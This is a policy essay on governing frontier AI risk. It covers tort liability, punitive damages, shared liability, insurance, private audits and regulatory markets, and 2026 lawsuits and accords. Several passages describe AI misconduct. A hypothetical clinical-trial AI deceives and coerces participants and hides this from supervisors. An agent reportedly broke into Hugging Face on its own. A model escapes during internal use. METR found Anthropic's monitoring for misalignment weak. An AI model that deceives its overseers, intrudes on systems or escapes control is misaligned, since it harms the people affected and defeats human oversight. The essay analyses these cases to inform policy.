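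The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much developers invest in safety. Suppose a new safeguard would cost $20 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm, but no company uses it yet. Under negligence, a developer that skips it has followed industry practice and will probably pay nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm, so adopting the safeguard would save it $30 million. Weil thinks this is a decisive advantage of strict liability, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe and the usual precautions are not enough. Negligence can also discourage a developer from investigating a danger, since claimants could use the records against it.

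Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would suppress useful work, because a developer pays for all the harm it does but captures only part of the benefit. Weil would still charge developers for the harm but subsidise the benefits directly.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to supplement regulation. They value its flexibility and think an industry would find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. But someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Cases take years, and most settle before a judge can clarify the law. The threat of a lawsuit also does least to deter developers that wrongly believe their models are safe, and these developers may be the most eager to release them. Finally, a company's assets limit the damages it can pay, as in the earlier model of care.

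Weil agrees that existing law fails to deter the largest harms, but would change the law to charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million in punitive damages.

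Courts would resist this. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that greatly exceed the compensation. Here the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Nine times would be $90 million in this case, less than 5% of what Weil's formula requires. Weil points to some precedents for high multiples and says that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. But a legislature could not overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution.

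If the law did allow such awards, they would greatly extend the reach of liability. A developer would need $1 trillion to pay for the catastrophe itself but only $2 billion to pay for the risk, an amount the largest companies can afford. A start-up with $100 million could pay only a twentieth of the award, so smaller firms' assets would still limit what they could pay.

It also returns for large firms if near misses are rare. Suppose, as Weil does, that nobody could enforce a judgment after the catastrophe. The developer then pays only if there is a near miss and the victims win their case. If n is the chance of this, q the chance of catastrophe and D the damage, the developer bears the full expected cost only if

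award = q × D ÷ n

Weil's figure of $2 billion is therefore high enough only if a near miss and a successful lawsuit are certain.

| Chance of a near miss and a successful suit | Award needed | Could a developer with $10 billion pay? | Could one with $800 billion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | $20 billion | No | Yes |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion | No | No |

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if small disasters are unlikely to precede large ones, but sees no strong reason to expect this. His own example suggests one, because he says the deceptive system could have done far more harm if it had hidden its intentions until it had a better opportunity, and a system that did so would give no warning. Weil also concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent catastrophes. A developer might then prevent the accidents that would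 have served as warnings without making a catastrophe much less likely.

Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that ChatGPT broke into Hugging Face on its own. The break-in may count as a warning. To apply Weil's formula, a jury would have to estimate how likely the same failure was to end in catastrophe. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, a $2 billion award would fall to $200 million. Weil fairly replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate before any system has failed.

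### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman (2025) proposes another way around the limit in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. When a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. The proposal is modelled on US state guaranty funds, which make surviving insurers cover a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was.

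Suppose a catastrophe costs $2 trillion and the developer responsible has $800 billion. Four equally risky rivals would split the remaining $1.2 trillion, owing $300 billion each. If better precautions at the first developer would cut the chance of this catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, each rival would save an expected $1.5 billion. That would give each a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards, share safety research with it and press it to slow down. Each might still wait for the others to act, but four companies can bargain far more easily than 8 billion people can.

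A developer might take less care if it expected its rivals to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer exhaust its own assets first. This leaves its incentives unchanged, so any improvement has to come from its rivals. They would need access to the developer's secrets, but cooperating carries antitrust risk, as the subscribers' suit shows. Friedman would therefore write an antitrust exemption into the law.

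Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to computing power, the number of a model's parameters and revenue from AI, but these measure a developer's size more than its care. A company that doubled its safety budget would still owe the same share. The scheme also depends on courts finding the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges, and it gives every other developer a reason to help defeat the claim.

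### When insurers reduce harm

An insurer can pay victims when a developer cannot, but insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, since someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout proposes a framework for working out when insurance reduces harm anyway. The first step is to check whether developers' incentives are distorted in ways an insurer could correct, and the second is to check whether the insurer would make the effort.

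Trout finds many problems to correct where catastrophes would harm outsiders, including the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, and overconfident founders. He gives less weight to companies having too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Commercial insurers seem unable to cover any one company for more than about $20 billion, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much themselves, so insurance would help more with start-ups. But $20 billion would cover only 0.4% of a disaster like the $5 trillion cyberattack Ball describes.

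Insurers can reduce harm by inspecting a company, charging more for bad practices or refusing cover. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly by the results. Specialists like this tend to do better than general insurers, and so do mutuals, which their policyholders own. Competition can discourage insurers from making clients safer, because a rival can then offer those clients a cheaper policy. Where companies are liable only for negligence, an insurer can also save money by keeping industry standards low, so that its clients are less often at fault.

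Trout concludes that a useful insurer for catastrophic AI risk is "unlikely to happen by default". Existing policies probably cover most small harms from AI, but almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Developers have little reason to buy more cover, and insurers have almost no past losses on which to base prices.

Requiring many companies to carry $100 million of general cover would not help much, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks from a financially strong insurer that is not a captive. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse amounts much above $500 million. Governments should therefore encourage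 developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers do not. For smaller amounts, insurers told him they might charge 6–10% of the sum insured. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year.

Trout discloses that he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and says that it did not fund the research. Compulsory insurance would probably create business for such firms, so his argument deserves careful checking. But he prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers, and he acknowledges that a badly designed mandate would achieve little.

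Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raise the main objection, that insurers will struggle to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from expanding too fast, and that insurers can require particular safeguards without pricing them exactly. His historical evidence is mixed. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on cyber policies that year came to only about a third of premiums. Insurers did much worse with dangers that neither they nor governments had foreseen, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long Covid lockdowns.

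Weil also supports compulsory insurance, with the required amount rising as models become more dangerous. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its model. The requirement is in effect a licence, with an insurer deciding who gets it. Because compulsory insurance is itself a mandatory rule, it cannot show that such rules are unnecessary. At most it shows that officials need not choose the precautions themselves.

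### The lawsuits of 2026

Most of the claims that American governments brought against OpenAI in 2026 concern its own users. Florida sued in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges in the complaint that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to advice on self-harm and murder, and that without a court order the public will suffer injuries with "no adequate remedy at law", meaning that money would not put them right.

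In September Florida went further and requested a temporary order against developing new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that rules should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company.

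Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, filing separately but sharing lawyers and much of their text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main charge is again that OpenAI called a harmful product safe. They also complain about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. Besides penalties, the states want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. If Weil is right that nobody knows how to guarantee this for very capable systems, the order would amount to a ban.

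The suit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November concerns harm to outsiders. The nonprofits want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Under California's unfair competition law, they allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. According to Swenson, the nonprofits say they have themselves been harmed because they had to divert resources from other work. That injury is far smaller than the possible end of civilisation, but people who are only exposed to a catastrophe have not yet lost anything that a court can easily measure.

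In all these cases, the plaintiffs want judges to decide in advance which models a company may build, as a regulator would. This suggests that the plaintiffs do not think compensation is enough, but it is not evidence that judges will agree. Judges are also badly placed to make these decisions, because a court hears only the evidence that the parties bring, has no technical staff of its own, and generally binds only the companies before it, so a win for Florida against OpenAI would not stop OpenAI's rivals.

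### Compensation and control

Liability could be efficient for harms that developers can pay for. An AI agent might, for example, do $50 million of damage to other companies' computers. If the owners can trace the damage to the developer, and the developer is liable even if it wasn't negligent, it has the right incentive to take precautions without an official telling it what to do. For catastrophes, efficiency depends on frequent near misses, solvent rivals or compulsory insurance, and no American court or legislature has yet adopted a scheme like Weil's, Friedman's or Trout's for frontier AI.

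A republican asks what an outsider can do before the harm occurs. The right to sue restrains the developer somewhat even then, because it knows that any outsider it injures could question its executives under oath. But a developer that can afford the damages still decides how much danger outsiders face.

Friedman's and Trout's schemes restrain the developer before harm occurs, but they give that power to other companies. Rivals would watch each other to protect their own money. A mutual would belong to the developers it inspected, and others would bear any damage beyond the $2 billion it had set aside. Outsiders could not dismiss its managers or appeal against its decision to insure a model. Their only control would be through the legislature that wrote the mandate, provided it kept the power to change the terms.

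A court order comes closer to what the republican wants, partly because a judge has to hear both sides and give reasons. But people have unequal control over who asks for the order. Floridians elect their attorney general, but nobody elected the four nonprofits to speak for everyone AI endangers. People abroad are in the weakest position. Even if they won in their own courts, they might need the developer's country to enforce the judgment, and Weil doubts that a treaty requiring the United States and China to enforce such judgments is feasible.

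## Whether private testing markets protect citizens

Courts mostly deal with harm after it has happened, whereas a tester can look for dangerous faults before a developer releases a model. Developers already hire outsiders to do this. According to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to study whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons. Supporters of private testing hope that a larger market of this kind would protect the public better than officials who struggle to keep up with the technology. Whether it would depends largely on who sets the standard, who chooses the tester, who pays, and what happens to a developer that fails.

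### Three ways to arrange a test

In the simplest arrangement, a developer chooses what testing to buy, including which dangers the tester examines, how long the work lasts and who sees the results. If the model fails, the developer can fix it, hire another tester or release it anyway.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes adding a legal reward for developers that pass private audits. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Certification would be voluntary. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped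 during internal use and defrauded people.

Ball compares developers to phone companies, which the law does not hold responsible for fraudsters' calls. People can use intelligence for almost anything, so almost any misuse is foreseeable, and he thinks no company could pay for all of it. The comparison works better for everyday fraud than for catastrophes. A phone company cannot listen to every call, but a developer can train its model to refuse help with a virus and can watch for people who keep asking. Ball lists both among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility.

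Hadfield and Clark would make testing compulsory. In their "regulatory markets", a government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve them, and requires each developer to buy the services of one. The government might define an outcome as a number, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a general principle. The private regulators work out the technical requirements, monitor the developers that hire them, and can fine them. Developers can choose their regulator and switch to another.

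This is meant to solve two problems that Hadfield and Clark identify. The "technical deficit" is that legislators and officials cannot turn a demand for safe AI into workable requirements quickly enough. The "democratic deficit" is that governments, lacking expertise, have left standards to industry, so companies accountable only to their owners make choices about values that the public should make.

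Hadfield and Clark accept that private standards are sometimes harmless. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for steamboat boilers, and everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Almost everyone also wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about how small the chance of one must be and how much useful technology they would give up to make it smaller, and engineers have no special authority on either question.

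| | Free purchase | Ball's certification | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | No | No | Yes |
| Who sets the standard? | The developer and its tester | The private certifier | Government sets the outcome, and the private regulator sets the method |
| Who chooses the tester? | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, from a licensed list |
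| Who pays? | Usually the developer | Presumably the developer | The developer |
| What does failure cost? | Whatever the developer decides | Protection from misuse lawsuits | Fines or new requirements |

Like compulsory insurance, regulatory markets are a form of mandatory safety regulation, so they are not evidence that such rules are unnecessary. They differ from other forms in who designs the tests. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy this oversight. Few executives ask for a duty that binds their own company, though this one would also let Anthropic pick its regulator.

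### What a developer gains from a lenient tester

All three arrangements let the developer choose who tests its models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 new models have a serious defect. A strict tester finds 90% of the defective models, a lenient one finds 50%, and neither fails a sound model.

| | Strict tester | Lenient tester |
|---|---|---|
| Defective models failed | 180 | 100 |
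| Defective models passed | 20 | 100 |
| Sound models passed | 800 | 800 |
| Share of all models passed | 82% | 90% |
| Share of passed models that are defective | 2.4% | 11% |

A developer that only wants a certificate will go to the lenient tester. A prudent developer also wants to know about defects, because a bad release could lose it customers or bring lawsuits. If failing a test costs $500 million in delays and repairs, and the lenient tester is 8 percentage points less likely to fail the model, choosing that tester saves the developer an expected $40 million. But the lenient tester is also 8 points more likely to pass a defective model. The developer therefore does better with the strict tester only if releasing a defective model would cost it more than $500 million.

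The strict tester is better for society if a defective release would cost everyone combined more than $500 million. If a defect would cost the developer $100 million and outsiders $5 billion, the developer will still pick the more lenient tester. This is the same externality as in the earlier model of care, except that the developer now also has a certificate.

Ball's proposed reward, immunity from misuse claims, could make lenient certification more attractive because it reduces what a developer would pay for a defective release. Ball foresees a "race to the bottom" and would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, in which case every developer it certified would lose its immunity. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since it could lose its own immunity after another client's disaster.

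The safeguard may still be too weak. If the immunity is worth $1 billion to a developer and a lenient certifier has a 2% chance of losing its licence in any year, using that certifier costs the developer an expected $20 million a year, half of what the developer saves on a single model. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence if most of the industry shared that certifier, because doing so would expose all those companies to lawsuits over one company's failure.

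### Paid inspectors in other industries

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept hiring its own auditors. Each plant in the other group received a randomly chosen auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians remeasured pollution at some of these plants to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

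Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. The plants responded by polluting less. Because the reform changed how auditors were selected, paid and supervised all at once, the trial does not show precisely how much each change contributed.

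Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that competition can make paid evaluators less reliable. They studied credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay and are usually paid by the borrower. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the business, but the share of corporate ratings issued by a third agency, Fitch, rose from about a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn compared industries where Fitch's share had grown a lot with others where it had grown little. Where Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. A likely explanation is that a reputation for accuracy is worth less to an agency when a rival can take its clients anyway.

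Car inspections show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages and other facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Because the state restricted what facilities could charge, leniency was one of the few ways they could compete.

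Only the Gujarat study was an experiment, and garages in crowded areas may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the studies cover three very different industries and all reached similar conclusions. Some AI testers are research groups whose staff took the job because they worry about the risks, and these groups may resist the pressure for longer than a garage would. But AI test results are harder to check. A technician in Gujarat could remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but nobody has an equally reliable instrument for finding out whether a model would deceive its developer.

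### Outside auditors in 2026

The federal government has so far left AI companies free to decide whether to buy testing, while securing a public promise from some of them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

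The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. Each is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each should also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the standards they might audit against, which the companies write themselves.

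A company could keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor, and it would break no federal law if it hired none. Because the White House has published the deadlines, the public would know if a company missed one. But Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, warn that voluntary schemes can weaken political support for binding rules by making an industry look more accountable than it is. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will be harder to abandon than voluntary ones.

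An October 2026 review of Anthropic gives some idea of what a demanding outsider can find. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The evaluation group METR examined this argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

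This is far more informative than a pass or a fail, because it tells readers that the reassurance may not last as the models keep improving. But METR had also seen examples that the public version left out, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public therefore knows that some of the most important evidence is unfavourable but cannot examine it. METR has historically taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it lacks the motive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. It still needs the companies to give it access, and a company that disliked one review could refuse to cooperate with the next.

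Testers also rely on employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

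The public evidence does not show who is right. On either account, OpenAI decided what its staff could tell an outside evaluator and how they could say it. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, including some that would help an attacker, so a testing law would need to specify what a tester may see and protect employees who answer the tester's questions. SB 53 protects employees who report to certain public authorities or to suitable people within the company, but not those who report to a private tester.

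### Developers that stay out

Under Ball's scheme, a developer can avoid even a licensed tester by not applying. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, likes the general idea but doubts it would work when it mattered most. A company that believes it is about to release a world-changing system may not care about lawsuits that would reach court years later, in a world it expects to look completely different, and would then have no reason to seek immunity. Leicht admits such cases are unusual, but thinks many of the ways AI could go badly wrong are concentrated in them.

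Ball's partial answer is that a developer that stayed out would still face ordinary liability and would lack a certificate that large corporate customers might want. He also says he is aiming for "a modicum of order", not complete control of AI development. That is a reasonable aim for most companies, but neither lawsuits nor customers would restrain a developer that expected to transform the economy within a year. A government could order such a company to wait, but a private certifier has no power over a company that is not its client.

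Leicht adds that governments would need their own experts for these emergencies, and might let that expertise decay if private bodies did all the everyday work. The reward for certification also attracts developers only while they fear tort liability. Ball considers tort law close to a lottery, in which juries with no special knowledge hand out very different awards for similar harms. If legislators made tort law fairer and more predictable, developers would have less reason to seek certification. Leicht objects that the scheme therefore depends on keeping a bad liability system in place.

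The reward for certification would make it harder for injured outsiders to get compensation. If an attacker used a certified model to injure a family, the family could sue the attacker, who would probably have no money, but in most cases could not sue the developer. Ball complains that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. The comparison does not support his proposal, because the vaccine programme exists to compensate victims and his outline includes no similar scheme.

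Ball is open to weaker forms of protection. The immunity might cover only incidents below a certain number of deaths or, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that level, a court might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the developer might have no protection at all. A bill in Ohio takes the middle course: Hadfield and Freedman report that it would give developers the presumption if they submitted to a licensed verifier. (Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.)

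For catastrophic risk, capped immunity is much better than full immunity because it leaves the developer's largest liabilities in place, but it also makes certification less attractive. Ball expects that some developers might decline certification if they received only a presumption. Legislators would therefore have to choose between a generous reward that weakens developers' incentives to prevent harm and a modest one that fewer developers accept. A compulsory scheme avoids this choice because it does not need to reward developers for joining.

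### Too few clients

However, making testing mandatory does not create a market. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that government approve frontier models much as it approves aircraft designs, makes three objections to regulatory markets. A handful of companies starting a few large projects a year could hardly support several competing regulators. Private regulators would have little reason to share what they learned, and their knowledge might be lost if they closed. Developers would also have to give small private firms extremely valuable details, perhaps including the model itself.

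The shortage of clients makes leniency worse. If six developers are split equally among three regulators, each regulator has two clients, and losing one would cost it about half its income. Hadfield and Clark recognise that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI. They suggest antitrust enforcement, limits on each regulator's market share and rules that make switching easier. But limits on market share would spread the same six developers among more regulators, and easier switching would make a client's threat to leave more credible.

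Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to work across borders. Each country would set its own goals and license the regulators that met them, so one regulator could serve clients in many countries. This would work well for facial recognition, their example, because many companies around the world might sell it. It would add much less for frontier models, because they have so few developers.

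Developers already give outside groups some access, so the objection about secrecy is not decisive. But Leicht expects governments to worry about secrecy too. They might exempt the most security-sensitive models, which are probably among the most dangerous, or require testers to meet expensive security standards that would keep new testers out of the market.

The Gujarat case suggests a way around the shortage. If developers paid into a common fund and a public body assigned the testers, three testers would be enough, because no developer could threaten to take its business elsewhere. Hadfield and Clark want competition because it gives regulators a reason to invest in better methods, and assignment would weaken that incentive. A bonus for finding defects that another tester had missed could restore it, since testers would then compete to find faults rather than to please developers.

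### Testing the testers

Hadfield and Clark's reply to the example of the lenient tester is that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protected the public, because the government would license only those that achieved the required outcomes. If a regulator let too many dangerous cars onto the road, the government would see this in the accident figures and revoke its licence.

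Catastrophes are too rare for a government to judge private regulators by their track records. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a lenient one have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a spotless record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. The government would most likely see two identical records, even though one regulator allowed twice the risk.

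A government could instead measure something that happens more often. According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Such targets are easy to check, but a model can meet them and still help a skilled attacker who asks in an unexpected way.

For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark propose a less mechanical scheme, in which the government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed company to attack its models and look for weaknesses (red-teaming). An expert group would license these companies if their work justified "high confidence" that a model would not help non-state attackers make certain biological weapons. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and revise their view as methods improved. This seems sensible,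 but the experts would be judging the testers' methods as well as their results. Hadfield and Clark partly concede that the government would therefore need much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply.

Officials could also set the testers an exam. Suppose they prepared ten models with hidden dangerous defects and licensed only testers that found at least eight. The strict tester in the earlier example would pass about 93% of the time and the lenient one about 5% of the time. The exam would serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. It would work best for dangers that officials already understood well enough to plant. It would work only if testers could not tell it from a real job, because otherwise they could make a special effort for the exam.

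None of this helps if the government does not supervise the private regulators. Hadfield and Clark, who support regulatory markets, warn of two cases where supervision failed. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their mistakes and no formal government oversight. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the American aviation regulator relied heavily on the company to certify its own systems and had too little money to supervise it properly. In a regulatory market, developers' fees would pay for the testing, but taxpayers would still have to pay for supervising the private regulators. Officials should find this easier than supervising a whole industry, since they would have perhaps five or ten regulators to watch, but an industry can capture officials as well as private regulators.

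### Accurate testers and accountable testers

Either a public or a private tester can meet the efficiency test, so long as it finds defects worth finding. For faults that harm only customers, a voluntary market in testing may be good enough. A bank that would bear the loss, for example, can insist on a strict tester and refuse to buy a model without its certificate. For faults that harm outsiders, the evidence favours the Gujarat rules: someone other than the developer should choose the tester, the fee should not depend on the result, and testers should be rewarded for accuracy, as measured by further checks. A failed test also needs consequences, since finding a defect achieves little if the developer can release the model anyway.

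Liability is still useful even when testing is good. In the example, 2.4% of the models that pass the strict tester are defective. If each defective model causes $5 billion of harm to outsiders, the average harm is about $122 million per certified model. A developer that had to pay for this harm would have a reason to look for faults the tester missed. Ball's full immunity would remove much of that reason where the harm came from misuse. Capping the immunity would preserve it for the largest losses, up to the amount the developer could pay.

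The republican test depends more on who can dismiss or ignore the tester than on how honest or skilled the tester is. A developer that buys testing voluntarily can do either. METR may be honest and skilled, but outsiders did not appoint it and cannot make a developer listen to it. If a tester's independence depends on the developer's continued willingness to cooperate, outsiders are left in something like the position of people under a kind master, who are treated well only as long as the master chooses.

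Ball's commission would give the public some control over certifiers, because it could investigate them and revoke their licences. But he denies it broad powers to make rules because he wants to protect the system from political interference. The private bodies would decide how safe a certified model had to be, and a developer that disliked every available standard could opt out of certification. Outsiders would lose most of their right to sue certified developers over misuse, which is one of the few powers they now have. Ball's scheme may therefore be worse on republican grounds than free purchase.

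Regulatory markets come closest, because developers could not opt out and an elected government would set the goals and could remove a regulator that failed to meet them. But experts and private regulators would have wide discretion in interpreting a goal such as "high confidence". For the public to control the level of danger, regulators would have to publish their reasons, and outsiders would need some way to challenge a decision to pass a model. Somebody answerable to the public would also have to see the evidence that companies keep confidential, such as the examples missing from the public version of METR's review. A developer should not be able to change regulators just because it has failed a test.

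This design would give people abroad a little protection, because their own governments could refuse to license a regulator they distrusted. A developer that used only that regulator could not then sell its models in their country. But someone could still use a model released elsewhere to attack them.

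## Whether the state would do better, and under which rules

A government that leaves testing to private regulators has to supervise them, and one that tests models itself has to test them well. The failings of developers do not show that a government would do so. The third premise of the case for mandatory rules is that a rule would bring citizens closer to the protection threshold without causing a greater loss of the same kind. That premise is false if officials are too ignorant, self-interested or powerful.

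### Imperfect companies and imperfect officials

In 2021 the philosopher Bartek Chomanski reviewed academic work calling for tougher regulation of large technology companies. Its authors distrusted the companies' voluntary codes of ethics, because executives and employees are flawed people with strong reasons to put their own interests first. Chomanski objected that the authors had not asked whether lawmakers and regulators have the same flaws. His argument runs roughly as follows:

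1. Voluntary codes fail because people in companies often follow their own interests instead of doing what justice requires.
2. People in government have interests too, such as re-election and bigger budgets, and the critics have not shown that officials are better people.
3. So laws may fail for the same reason as the codes.
4. Anyone who recommends laws must therefore explain why officials will behave better than executives, or show that it does no harm if they don't.

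Chomanski draws on the economist Randall Holcombe to explain how laws go wrong. Legislators are a small group who can easily bargain with each other and with lobbyists, while millions of voters cannot. Voters are therefore in the same position as the outsiders in Coase's problem. Elections only partly correct this, because voters need time to learn about an issue and must choose between bundles of policies. A government that fails on AI may be re-elected because voters like its tax policy.

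Chomanski concedes that the same burden falls on anyone who wants to change the existing arrangement, including advocates of less regulation. In 2021 that meant people who wanted new laws. Now that California has a frontier safety law, someone who wants Congress to override it has to explain why developers would behave well enough without it. Because the burden shifts whenever the law changes, we cannot use it to decide which arrangement is better. The useful part of the argument is therefore the requirement to make equally realistic assumptions about both sides.

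Advocates of regulation can meet that demand without claiming that officials are better people. In the earlier game between two developers, a developer gained an extra $30 billion by rushing, and a regulator's salary does not depend on that money. Officials have other temptations, such as a later job with a developer. They may also be too cautious, since approving a model that causes a disaster could end a career, while few people notice when a useful product arrives late. But these motives differ from the developer's, which is useful even if officials are no more conscientious. Suppose a developer's safety team and a regulator each stop 60% of dangerous releases, and their errors are independent. Together they stop 84%. If each also wrongly stops 5% of safe releases, together they stop nearly 10%. The benefit shrinks if both tend to make the same mistakes, for example because the regulator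 relies on the developer's own test results.

Another reply is that a legislature can repeal a bad rule but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. This is a good reason to accept some mistaken restrictions, but rules are harder to undo than the reply implies. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, observe that regulatory regimes tend to persist once governments commit to them. They also think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on burning dirtier fuels. Those deaths are irreversible too, and the loss of political freedom under a government that controlled the most capable AI might also be. The reply is therefore strongest for rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

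### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when powerful organisations turn regulation to their own advantage. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture and that existing proposals for preventing it are inadequate. The subject is technical, the stakes are high, and a few large companies hold much of the expertise.

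Capture can happen without bribery. Economists tell a story in which Baptists supported American laws against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, who sincerely fear disaster, while large developers may profit from the rules that follow. A rule that costs $50 million a year to comply with would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $500 million.

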